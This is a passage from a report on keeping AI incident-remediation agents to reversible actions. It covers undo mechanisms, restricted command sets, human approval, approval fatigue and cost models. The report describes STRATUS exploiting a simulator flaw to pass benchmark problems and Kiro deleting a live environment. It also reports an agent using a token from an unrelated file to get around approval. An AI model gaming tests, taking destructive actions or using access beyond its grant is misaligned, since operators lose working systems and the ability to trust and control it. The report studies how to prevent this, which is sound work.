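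The full system took about 13 and a half minutes per problem, while the best competing agent, which solved six problems, averaged less than four. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems, and at least five times in more than 30%. The table counts completed repairs and doesn't measure the harm done by failed attempts, so it is good evidence that undo helps an agent find a repair but weaker evidence that undo protects users.

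On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), at an average of 29 minutes and $6.11 each. The benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. However, in eight of the problems STRATUS exploited a flaw in the simulation. The program that injected the faults did not recognise a pod after a restart, so restarting the failed pods one by one removed the fault. In a real system, a restart would not fix a wrong setting or a failing disk.

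GPT-4o is now an old model, and STRATUS did much worse with the smaller GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.3, solving three of the 13 AIOpsLab problems with each. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides newer results on 90 problems, with three runs per problem. The benchmark hides the fault injection from the agent and checks whether the service has really recovered. It can also add noise, meaning brief, unrelated faults like those in a production system.

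| Agent and model | Failures repaired without noise | Failures repaired with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues, some of whom also built STRATUS, attribute its top score to undo and retry. Their results give this limited support. Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo mechanism, used the same model and scored within three percentage points of STRATUS in the quiet environment and 15 points higher in the noisy one. Clark and colleagues also did not include a version of STRATUS without undo in the comparison. A stronger model may need undo less than GPT-4o did, perhaps because its early attempts do less damage.

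Agents can often repair a failure they have misdiagnosed. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, and Claude Code repaired 54%. STRATUS needed an average of 3.8 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The ability to undo a failed attempt is most useful when the diagnosis is wrong, for the same reason that human responders roll back before they know the cause.

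There is better evidence that going back helps newer models, but it comes from long engineering assignments rather than incidents. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let an agent choose an earlier checkpoint to return to when it was stuck. The system restored the agent's files and its record of the work up to that point, and added a note about what had failed since. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini completed more assignments this way than by carrying on from the current state or starting again with notes from earlier attempts. Having another model block actions it considered unsafe did not reliably help.

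An incident would be a harder test for AgentRewind than the assignments were, because the agent learned after each submission which requirement it had failed, while a responder may not know for some time whether a repair has worked. AgentRewind also restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, which are how a remediation agent does most of its work.

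### Seven commands and nothing else

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) restricts the agent to writing a plan that uses only seven commands. A small separate program, which Bindschaedler calls a microkernel, checks the plan before carrying it out. The agent has no access to a command line or to the cloud provider's interface, so if it misjudges an incident, the worst it can do is misuse the seven commands.

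| Command | What it does | Declared effect type | How the microkernel recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Restarts a service | Restartable | Repeats the restart |
| Drain | Moves traffic away from a service | Compensable | Restores the traffic |
| Restore traffic | Sends the traffic back | Reversible | Drains the service again |
| Circuit break | Stops calls to an unstable service | Reversible | Resets to the default |
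| Rate limit | Caps the number of requests | Reversible | Removes the limit |
| Scale | Adds or removes capacity | Reversible | Scales by the opposite amount |
| Roll back configuration | Returns to earlier settings | Compensable | Restores the replaced settings |

Every command must declare its effect type. The microkernel can safely repeat a restartable command. A reversible command has a fixed inverse that the microkernel can apply by itself. A compensable command needs a compensating step, which the plan must include. None of the seven commands is irreversible, and an operator would have to authorise any irreversible command separately.

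Before it runs a plan, the microkernel checks that the agent has permission for each command, that the target is one of the services involved in the incident, and that no other plan is changing the same service. It would reject an attempt to drop a database table, because that is irreversible, or to restart the shopping cart during an unrelated failure. The agent receives the reason for the rejection and can revise its plan up to three times. If a step fails, the microkernel can reverse or compensate for the completed steps.

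Bindschaedler's system checks targets because restarting one service can disrupt many others. In records from Alibaba, restarting a single service would affect eight services in the median case and 177 in the worst. Another part of the system therefore uses recent requests to identify which services depend on each other. If more than 20 services call a service, the agent must drain it before restarting it.

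Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. In a simulation, an agent with full command-line access did harm in 77% of 100 incidents. Restricting it to the seven commands reduced this to 24%, and adding a second AI agent to review each plan reduced it to 4%.

He then injected faults into a running test application, a small social network with ten services. The unrestricted agent did harm in 90% of 30 incidents. When limited to the seven commands, the agent did no harm in 30 incidents, nor in another 50 with the reviewing agent added. These samples are small, and by Bindschaedler's confidence interval the true rate of harm with the commands alone could be as high as 12%. He found no harm in a further 100 incidents that covered five types of fault.

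The improvement would probably be smaller with a current model. Bindschaedler used GPT-4, which is even older than the model in the STRATUS tests, and an agent that does harm in nine out of ten incidents leaves a lot of room for improvement. His definition of harm excludes short disruptions and lost data, so a result of 0% means only that no action caused a sustained slowdown or rise in errors. The simulated figures also depend on a model of harm that he calibrated to agents' behaviour.

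A declared effect type can also be wrong for a particular service. Bindschaedler labels scaling as reversible and a restart as safe to repeat, although either can destroy data that exists only on one server. He says the types describe how the microkernel recovers from a failed step and don't guarantee that a command is safe. Under the stricter classes in the previous section, the listed actions are at least as much compensable as reversible.

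The microkernel can also approve the wrong set of services if the records of requests are incomplete. When the system sampled half of the requests, it detected only 46% of the connections between services. A plan might then leave out a service that had to restart with the others.

The agent made recovery slower where it was already fast. Kubernetes automatically restarts programs that fail, and services that only other services call recovered this way in about 10 seconds. With the agent, they took about 23 seconds, because the AI models needed 13 seconds to diagnose the fault, write a plan and review it. Services that receive traffic from outside took almost the same time either way, 73 seconds with the agent and 75 without. A team could avoid most of the delay by calling the agent only if a service is still failing after the automatic restart.

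STRATUS gives an agent more freedom. For example, the agent can correct a wrong port number in a service's settings, as long as it records the old one. Bindschaedler's agent can only restore earlier settings, which doesn't help if the port number was never right. But its seven commands don't need a snapshot of the whole system, and most bad plans never reach the system. Bindschaedler suggests that a team could combine the two methods.

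### When the agent doesn't know whether it acted

An agent can undo an action only if it knows what the action did. Suppose an agent asks the cloud provider to add two servers to a service that has ten, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent doesn't know whether the provider added them. If the provider did add them and the agent repeats the request, the service ends up with 14 servers. If the provider didn't add them and the agent tries to undo the request by removing two, the service is left with eight during an incident.

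The agent can avoid both errors by requesting a total of 12 servers instead of two more, and by requesting the original ten to undo the change. It can safely repeat either request. Bindschaedler's scaling command specifies how many servers to add or remove, so his microkernel would have to check the number of servers before repeating or reversing a request that received no reply. STRATUS is less exposed to this problem because its undo restores a recorded state.

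*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents cope when an action takes effect but the confirmation never arrives. Its main experiment tests whether an agent can safely retry an action, not whether it can undo one, despite the benchmark's name. The experiment uses 12 tasks, such as transferring money or changing a database's structure. An agent performs each task twice under the same conditions, except that one action's confirmation is lost in the second run.

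Two small Llama models completed the task in 83.5% of fault-free runs. When Sah and colleagues looked only at cases where the agent had shown it could do the task, it recovered from the lost reply in 46.7% of them, across three recovery methods combined.

Agents that tried again recovered in 42.8% of these cases, but in 53.3% of all their runs with a fault they did something twice, such as charging a customer a second time. Keeping a local log of actions raised recovery only to 43.9%, because the log recorded what the agent had requested but not whether the other computer had done it.

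The third method was to attach an idempotency key, a label that identifies a request. A server that supports such keys records the ones it has processed and does not repeat the action if the same key arrives again. With keys, agents recovered in 53.5% of the cases, 10.7 percentage points more than by just trying again, but the difference was not statistically significant. That average covers all 12 tasks, only three of which used a server that supports keys. In those three, the agents always recovered and never repeated an action.

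Sah and colleagues later tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which completed 79.2% of the tasks without a fault. The models recovered from a lost reply in only 21.5% of the relevant cases when they tried again without keys, and in 33.2% with keys. When the researchers changed the servers so that all 12 tasks supported keys, recovery rose to 97.2%, with no repeated actions. A team can therefore gain more from improving the interfaces its agent uses than from waiting for a better model.

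If a server doesn't support keys, the agent can check whether the action took effect before trying again. On four of the tasks, this check raised the two newer models' recovery rate from 43.1% to 75.0%.

Actions that stop halfway are harder to recover from. Sah and colleagues interrupted changes on the same four tasks, and retrying, using keys, and keeping a local log each failed every time. Checking first worked in 25.9% of cases, and all of those successes came from a task that deployed a new version of a cloud service. In that task, the agent could see that the new version was already running, so it switched the traffic over. In another task, an interrupted Git operation left behind a lock file that the recovery method had no way to remove.

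If the system records an action only after receiving confirmation, an undo will skip any action that was left half-finished. It is safer to record the intended change and the old state before sending the command, and to compare the real state with that record before reversing anything. The agent also needs permission to clean up what an interrupted command leaves behind.

### Where agents have to stop and ask

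How much an agent may do without approval varies widely. Google's AI Operator acts alone in minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that allows much less without approval. It helps security staff catch intruders who use stolen passwords to move from machine to machine.

When a computer makes an unusual number of login attempts, a trained program in Sentinel-RL chooses among five actions. It can consult the security software on the affected machines, the directory of user accounts, a source of known threats or the firewall, or it can end the investigation with a verdict. It can't give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. One language model then explains the recommendation to an analyst, and another checks that the evidence supports it. Anything that would change the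 infrastructure, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account, waits until a person clicks to approve it.

On its own, the system only gathers information and makes recommendations, so it does nothing that would need to be undone. This is stricter than allowing every reversible action, and security work offers some reasons for it. Reconnecting a server that was wrongly isolated doesn't recover the sales lost while it was disconnected, and reversing a correct isolation lets the intruder back into the machine.

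On recorded attacks from a research dataset, the trained program had a precision of 0.91, so about nine in every 100 of its detections were false. That error rate is too high to let the program isolate important servers automatically. Human approval helps only if the analyst has time to think. The median time from detection to approval in the tests was 6.3 seconds, and an analyst who reads and questions the explanation will need longer. The intruder can keep moving while the analyst decides.

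Teams that buy a commercial agent instead of building their own face the same decision. Clark and colleagues list AWS DevOps Agent, Azure SRE Agent and Devin Oncall among the agents available, and Devin's maker advertises that Devin answers alerts first and escalates to a human when needed. Whatever a product's own settings allow, the customer can also limit the agent through the credentials they give it. With read-only access, an agent can investigate and recommend a repair but not carry it out. A team could then add permission to restart one service or restore its previous settings, but not to delete anything.

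Limits set in an agent's credentials hold even if the agent ignores its instructions or finds another way to send a command, as the agent at PocketOS did. That agent sent a request with a token from an unrelated file, and an approval step for its usual tools might not have stopped it.

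## What the limit prevents and what it costs

Limiting agents to reversible actions will prevent some disasters, but it slows some repairs and leaves others unfinished. An outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell whether the limit would have helped.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an AWS system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it, the Financial Times reported in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment." Kiro had the same permissions as an operator, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

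Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption was limited to one of 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. No customer asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

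The Financial Times reported a second incident involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. The misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources explain why it did so. Amazon doesn't mention the deletion in its rebuttal.

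A reversible-only rule would probably have stopped Kiro if separate software had enforced it and treated every deletion of a live environment as irreversible. Enforcing the rule through the engineer's role would have left the same gap that the role already had. Relying on the agent's own judgement would have been no safer, because engineers can often rebuild an environment from a template, and an agent could easily mistake "delete and recreate" for a slow restart. Even if everything was restored, customers had to wait 13 hours, so the rule needs to limit how long restoration may take as well as test whether it is possible.

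Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production. This form of human approval would have helped here only if the reviewer had noticed what the deletion would do.

### Repairs that the rule would block

Some incidents can be resolved only with an action that can't be fully undone. In each of the four below, an agent limited to reversible actions could contain the harm but not finish the repair.

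| Incident | Step that ends it | What the step may destroy | Safer first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt messages block a queue of work | Discard the queue | Every task still in it | Pause the queue and copy it |
| The main database fails and its replica lags behind | Promote the replica | Writes the replica never received | Let users read from the replica but not write |
| A secret key leaks | Revoke the key | Access for programs that still use it | Disable the key, if the owner can enable it again |
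| An intruder controls a server | Wipe the server | Unsaved data and traces of the intruder | Isolate the server and copy its disk |

The queue is the easiest case, because a complete copy makes discarding it reversible. The replica is harder. Read-only service keeps the missing writes recoverable for as long as the old database might come back, but an online shop that can't accept orders is still down for most purposes.

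Waiting to revoke a leaked key is more dangerous than revoking it. While the agent waits for approval, a stranger may be copying customer records, and nobody can undo that. A rule that covers only the agent's actions does not prevent harm caused by its inaction. A company could authorise the agent in advance to disable any key that appears in public, and accept that some programs will fail until they get a new one.

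How much the rule hinders remediation depends on how often incidents need an irreversible repair. The Microsoft Teams figures don't show this, because they are grouped by type of repair, not by whether the repair can be undone. An "infrastructure change", for example, could mean added capacity, which is easy to remove, or a failover that loses data.

The commands agents choose in simulated incidents give a rough idea of what the limit would prevent. In tests by Clark and colleagues, deletions made up 5% to 11% of the commands that changed the system. Many of these deletions may be harmless, since Kubernetes replaces a deleted pod automatically.

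Restarts are the larger problem for a strict rule because they are compensable at best. The command that Claude Code and Codex used to restart services accounted for 29% to 40% of the changes they made to repair a system. Adding deletions raises the share to between 38% and 51%. For STRATUS, which tends to edit settings instead, restarts and deletions together made up 16% to 20%. The true shares are probably higher, since editing a program's settings in Kubernetes often restarts it too.

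Some faults can't be repaired without a restart. In the metastable failures that Clark and colleagues simulated, the agent had to correct the bad setting and also restart the affected services to clear the traffic they had built up. A workable rule must therefore allow some compensable actions, such as restarting a service that keeps nothing important in memory.

These figures are counts of commands in a benchmark, so they don't show what share of real incidents need an irreversible step. A team can estimate its own share by going through last year's incident reports and noting whether the step that ended each incident was reversible.

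### GitHub's day of degraded service

The second drawback is delay, and GitHub once accepted a long delay to avoid losing data. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut the connection between GitHub's main US East Coast data centre and a network hub for 43 seconds. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), this was long enough for Orchestrator, the program that manages GitHub's databases, to promote West Coast replicas to main databases. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started writing to those databases.

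The East Coast databases held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, and the West Coast databases soon held nearly 40 minutes of writes that the East lacked. Engineers could have switched back to the East and dropped the newer writes. They decided to keep those writes, although East Coast applications could not cope with the delay of sending each write across the country, and the site became unusable for many people.

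To return safely, the engineers restored the East Coast databases from backups and then copied the newer writes across. This took hours because some databases held several terabytes and the backups were in remote storage. All the main databases were back in the East by 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of read replicas were hours behind and showed users old data. GitHub also paused webhooks and builds of the websites it hosts for users, which left more than five million notifications and 80,000 builds to process. It declared the incident over after 24 hours and 11 minutes.

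GitHub didn't publish an estimate of what the quicker route would have lost, but it gave one figure that allows a rough guess. One of its busiest database clusters had 954 writes that had not reached the West Coast. If they accumulated over the full 43 seconds, that cluster received about 22 writes a second, and 40 minutes of writes would come to

954/43 × 2,400 ≈ 53,000.

If they accumulated in only ten seconds, the total would be about 229,000. Both figures assume a constant rate, and the slow connection may have reduced it. The figures also leave out every other cluster.

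Engineers could have saved the dropped writes in a log and merged them later, so the quick route was not necessarily irreversible. But GitHub needed several teams to analyse the small number of writes stranded in the East, and was still reconciling them when it published its analysis on 30 October. The quick route would have left at least fifty times as many writes to reconcile, which could have taken months. In the meantime, comments and issues that people had already seen would have been missing from the site.

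For a site that stores other people's work, accepting a day of poor service to avoid this seems reasonable. A service that counts page views should probably switch back at once. GitHub's cautious route still lost about 200,000 webhook notifications, which expired while waiting and were dropped by the system.

The failover that started the incident was an automatic remediation action, and it was reversible only until the first new write arrived. If Orchestrator had needed a person's approval to move the databases across the country, the connection would have come back before anyone could answer. GitHub planned to stop Orchestrator from moving databases between regions. If a whole data centre burned down, the same restriction would prolong the outage, because users would have to wait for an engineer while a healthy replica went unused.

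### Approving without reading

Human approval protects a system only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when an agent asks too often and people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic measured the effect in a study of 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

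Anthropic also tested a separate classifier that reviews each command and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a tester review whatever the classifier let through would have raised the total only to 943.

The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose. An engineer who might delete a company's database has more reason to read carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers performed badly.

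Complaints from ordinary use also suggest that user approval is a weak safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, including some of the same ones, the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains.

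Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because they used agents more. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits, so the true figure could well be higher.

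A remediation agent could tire out the engineer who approves its actions before it requests anything dangerous. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before they made their first change. If each command needed approval, the engineer would already have clicked "approve" about twenty times when the first dangerous request arrived. Exempting reads and exactly reversible changes would let engineers focus on the remaining requests. How much this reduces interruptions depends on the work, however. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of office and customer-service tasks, their classification still produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run.

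People also seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. The higher rate shows that people read the plans, but not that they catch dangerous plans more often, since some rejections are surely matters of taste. An operator could therefore ask the agent to submit a whole repair for approval and describe its effects in plain words. "Delete this 500 GB volume; the newest backup is 16 hours old" is much harder to approve without thinking than a request that gives only the volume's identifier.

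### Paying for more undo

A company can reduce both delay and approval requests by making more actions reversible. The extra storage is often cheap. Thirty full copies of the shop's database cost $225 a month at Railway's price. However, a longer undo window also means that the shop keeps personal data it may have to erase.

Engineers' time usually costs more. Engineers have to build a delayed deletion, give the agent permission to cancel it, and test that the data comes back. This work continues as the system changes. Anthropic describes a similar burden with sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent can do little damage. It says sandboxes are safe, but somebody has to configure each new capability.

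Suppose that building and testing a delayed deletion takes an engineer 120 hours at $100 an hour, or $12,000. The agent can then handle four incidents a month without waiting 15 minutes for approval each time, which cuts outages by a total of one hour a month. The online shop takes about 35 orders a minute, so it would keep about 2,100 orders a month that it would otherwise lose. At a profit of $5 per order, that is roughly $10,500 a month, and the work pays for itself in less than five weeks. For an internal reporting tool that nobody uses at night, the work might never pay for itself.

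The calculation leaves out the risk that people who supervise an agent might become careless, as McKinley feared developers would if they had an undo button. If supervisors start approving deletions because "it's only a soft delete", they will eventually approve one on a system where deletion is permanent.

### When approval pays for itself

Whether approval is worth the delay depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much each error costs. Suppose that ten incidents a month need an irreversible step, and that approval adds 15 minutes to each. The limit costs 150 minutes of outage a month. An unsupervised agent errs in one of 50 such steps, which is 0.2 errors a month, or one every five months. If approvers catch every error, approval pays when

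0.2 × D > 150, or D > 750 minutes,

where D is the length of the outage that one error causes. The outage attributed to Kiro lasted 13 hours, or 780 minutes, so it would just have justified the delay if every minute of outage mattered equally.

The number of incidents doesn't affect the threshold, because doubling it would double both the total delay and the number of errors. In general, approval is worthwhile when D > a/(e × c), where a is the delay per step, e is the agent's error rate and c is the share of errors that approvers catch. The table shows the threshold for D in hours when the delay is 15 minutes per step.

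| Agent's error rate | Approvers catch all errors | They catch half | They catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 18 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 12.5 hours | 25 hours | 92 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 50 hours | 100 hours | 368 hours |

The last column uses the result of Anthropic's study. That result is probably too pessimistic for engineers who see ten requests a month, but it shows how quickly approval loses its value when approvers are inattentive. With an error rate of 1 in 50, waiting for an inattentive approver is worthwhile only if a single error would cause an outage of almost four days.

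Approvers also refuse some correct steps. If they wrongly refuse one in 20, and each refusal prolongs the outage by an hour, the 750-minute threshold rises to about 900 minutes.

Shortening the delay helps as much as catching more errors. The agent can often take a reversible step first, such as draining traffic, so that users are served while somebody reads the approval request. If this works in six of the ten incidents, approval delays only the other four. The monthly delay falls to 60 minutes and the threshold to 300 minutes. An automatic check could lower the threshold much further. If the check took half a minute and caught 89% of errors, it would be worthwhile for any error that caused more than about 28 minutes of outage. However, Anthropic's 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands in coding sessions, and a mistaken repair may look sensible, as promoting the West Coast replicas presumably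 did.

Data loss isn't measured in minutes, so a team has to decide how long an outage it would accept to avoid it. In a rare public example, GitHub accepted about a day of degraded service to preserve 40 minutes of writes. Averages are also a poor guide to errors that a company might not survive. A firm that would close if it lost its only customer database should not let an agent risk that once every five months, however many minutes of downtime the agent saves in between.

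### Four policies compared

The table compares four policies on a larger version of the same example. The team now has 40 incidents a month, of which 30 end with a reversible step and ten need an irreversible one. A person takes 15 minutes to approve a step, or 25 minutes to work it out and carry it out alone. The agent makes an error in one of every 50 steps of either kind, and an error in a reversible step adds ten minutes of outage. Approvers catch 90% of errors, and people working alone are assumed to make none, which makes the stricter policies look better than they are. The table gives the minutes of outage each policy adds per month, for three values of D.

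| Policy | D = 300 minutes | D = 2,000 minutes | D = 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversible-only | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Reversible, with approval for the rest | 162 | 196 | 356 |
| Unrestricted | 66 | 406 | 2,006 |

Unrestricted access is best when mistakes do little damage. It lets the agent act on every kind of incident without waiting for someone to respond. A team might reasonably choose it for a test environment, or for servers that resize images and keep no data, where the worst outcome is a short outage and a rebuild. The case for it depends heavily on the error rate. Bindschaedler's unrestricted agent, which used an old model, did harm in 90% of incidents, so a team that assumes an error rate of 2% needs evidence from its own system before relying on that figure.

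Requiring approval for irreversible steps is the best policy in the middle of the range, between about 830 and 5,000 minutes. The agent does the slow work of diagnosis and preparation, and a person decides only on the few steps that can't be undone. This helps only if the person reads what they are approving. With these numbers, approval can be better than both letting the agent act on its own and having an engineer do the job only if approvers catch more than 60% of errors, which is the ratio of the two delays (15/25). At the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, approval would never be the best choice.

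When an irreversible error would be ruinous, the reversible-only policy is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention late at night. An engineer who has to work out a deletion is more likely to notice that it targets the wrong volume than one who is only asked to approve it. This benefit is lost if the engineer copies the agent's suggested command into a terminal, which is just a slower form of approval. The policy also needs people who can take over quickly and a correct list of which actions are reversible. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues seem to want something similar. When they were asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of their responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

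Read-only access is never the best policy in the table, because the example assumes that reversible mistakes are rare and do little harm. It would do better than the reversible-only policy if those mistakes caused more than 25 minutes of harm per step on average, for example if the agent erred in one of four steps and each error did 120 minutes of harm before somebody undid it. That much harm is possible with a new agent on an unfamiliar system, or where even a brief disruption is dangerous, as in a hospital. Read-only access also has the best evidence behind it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI agents that operate networks and cloud services, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations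 or act on their own.

Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's autonomy as a ladder. Each rung specifies which tools the agent may use to read, which it may use to write, and which checks it can't bypass. A company can put the same agent on different rungs for different services. The online shop could leave the agent unrestricted on its image servers, require approval for irreversible changes to its order database, and allow only read access to payments until the agent has made correct recommendations for some months.
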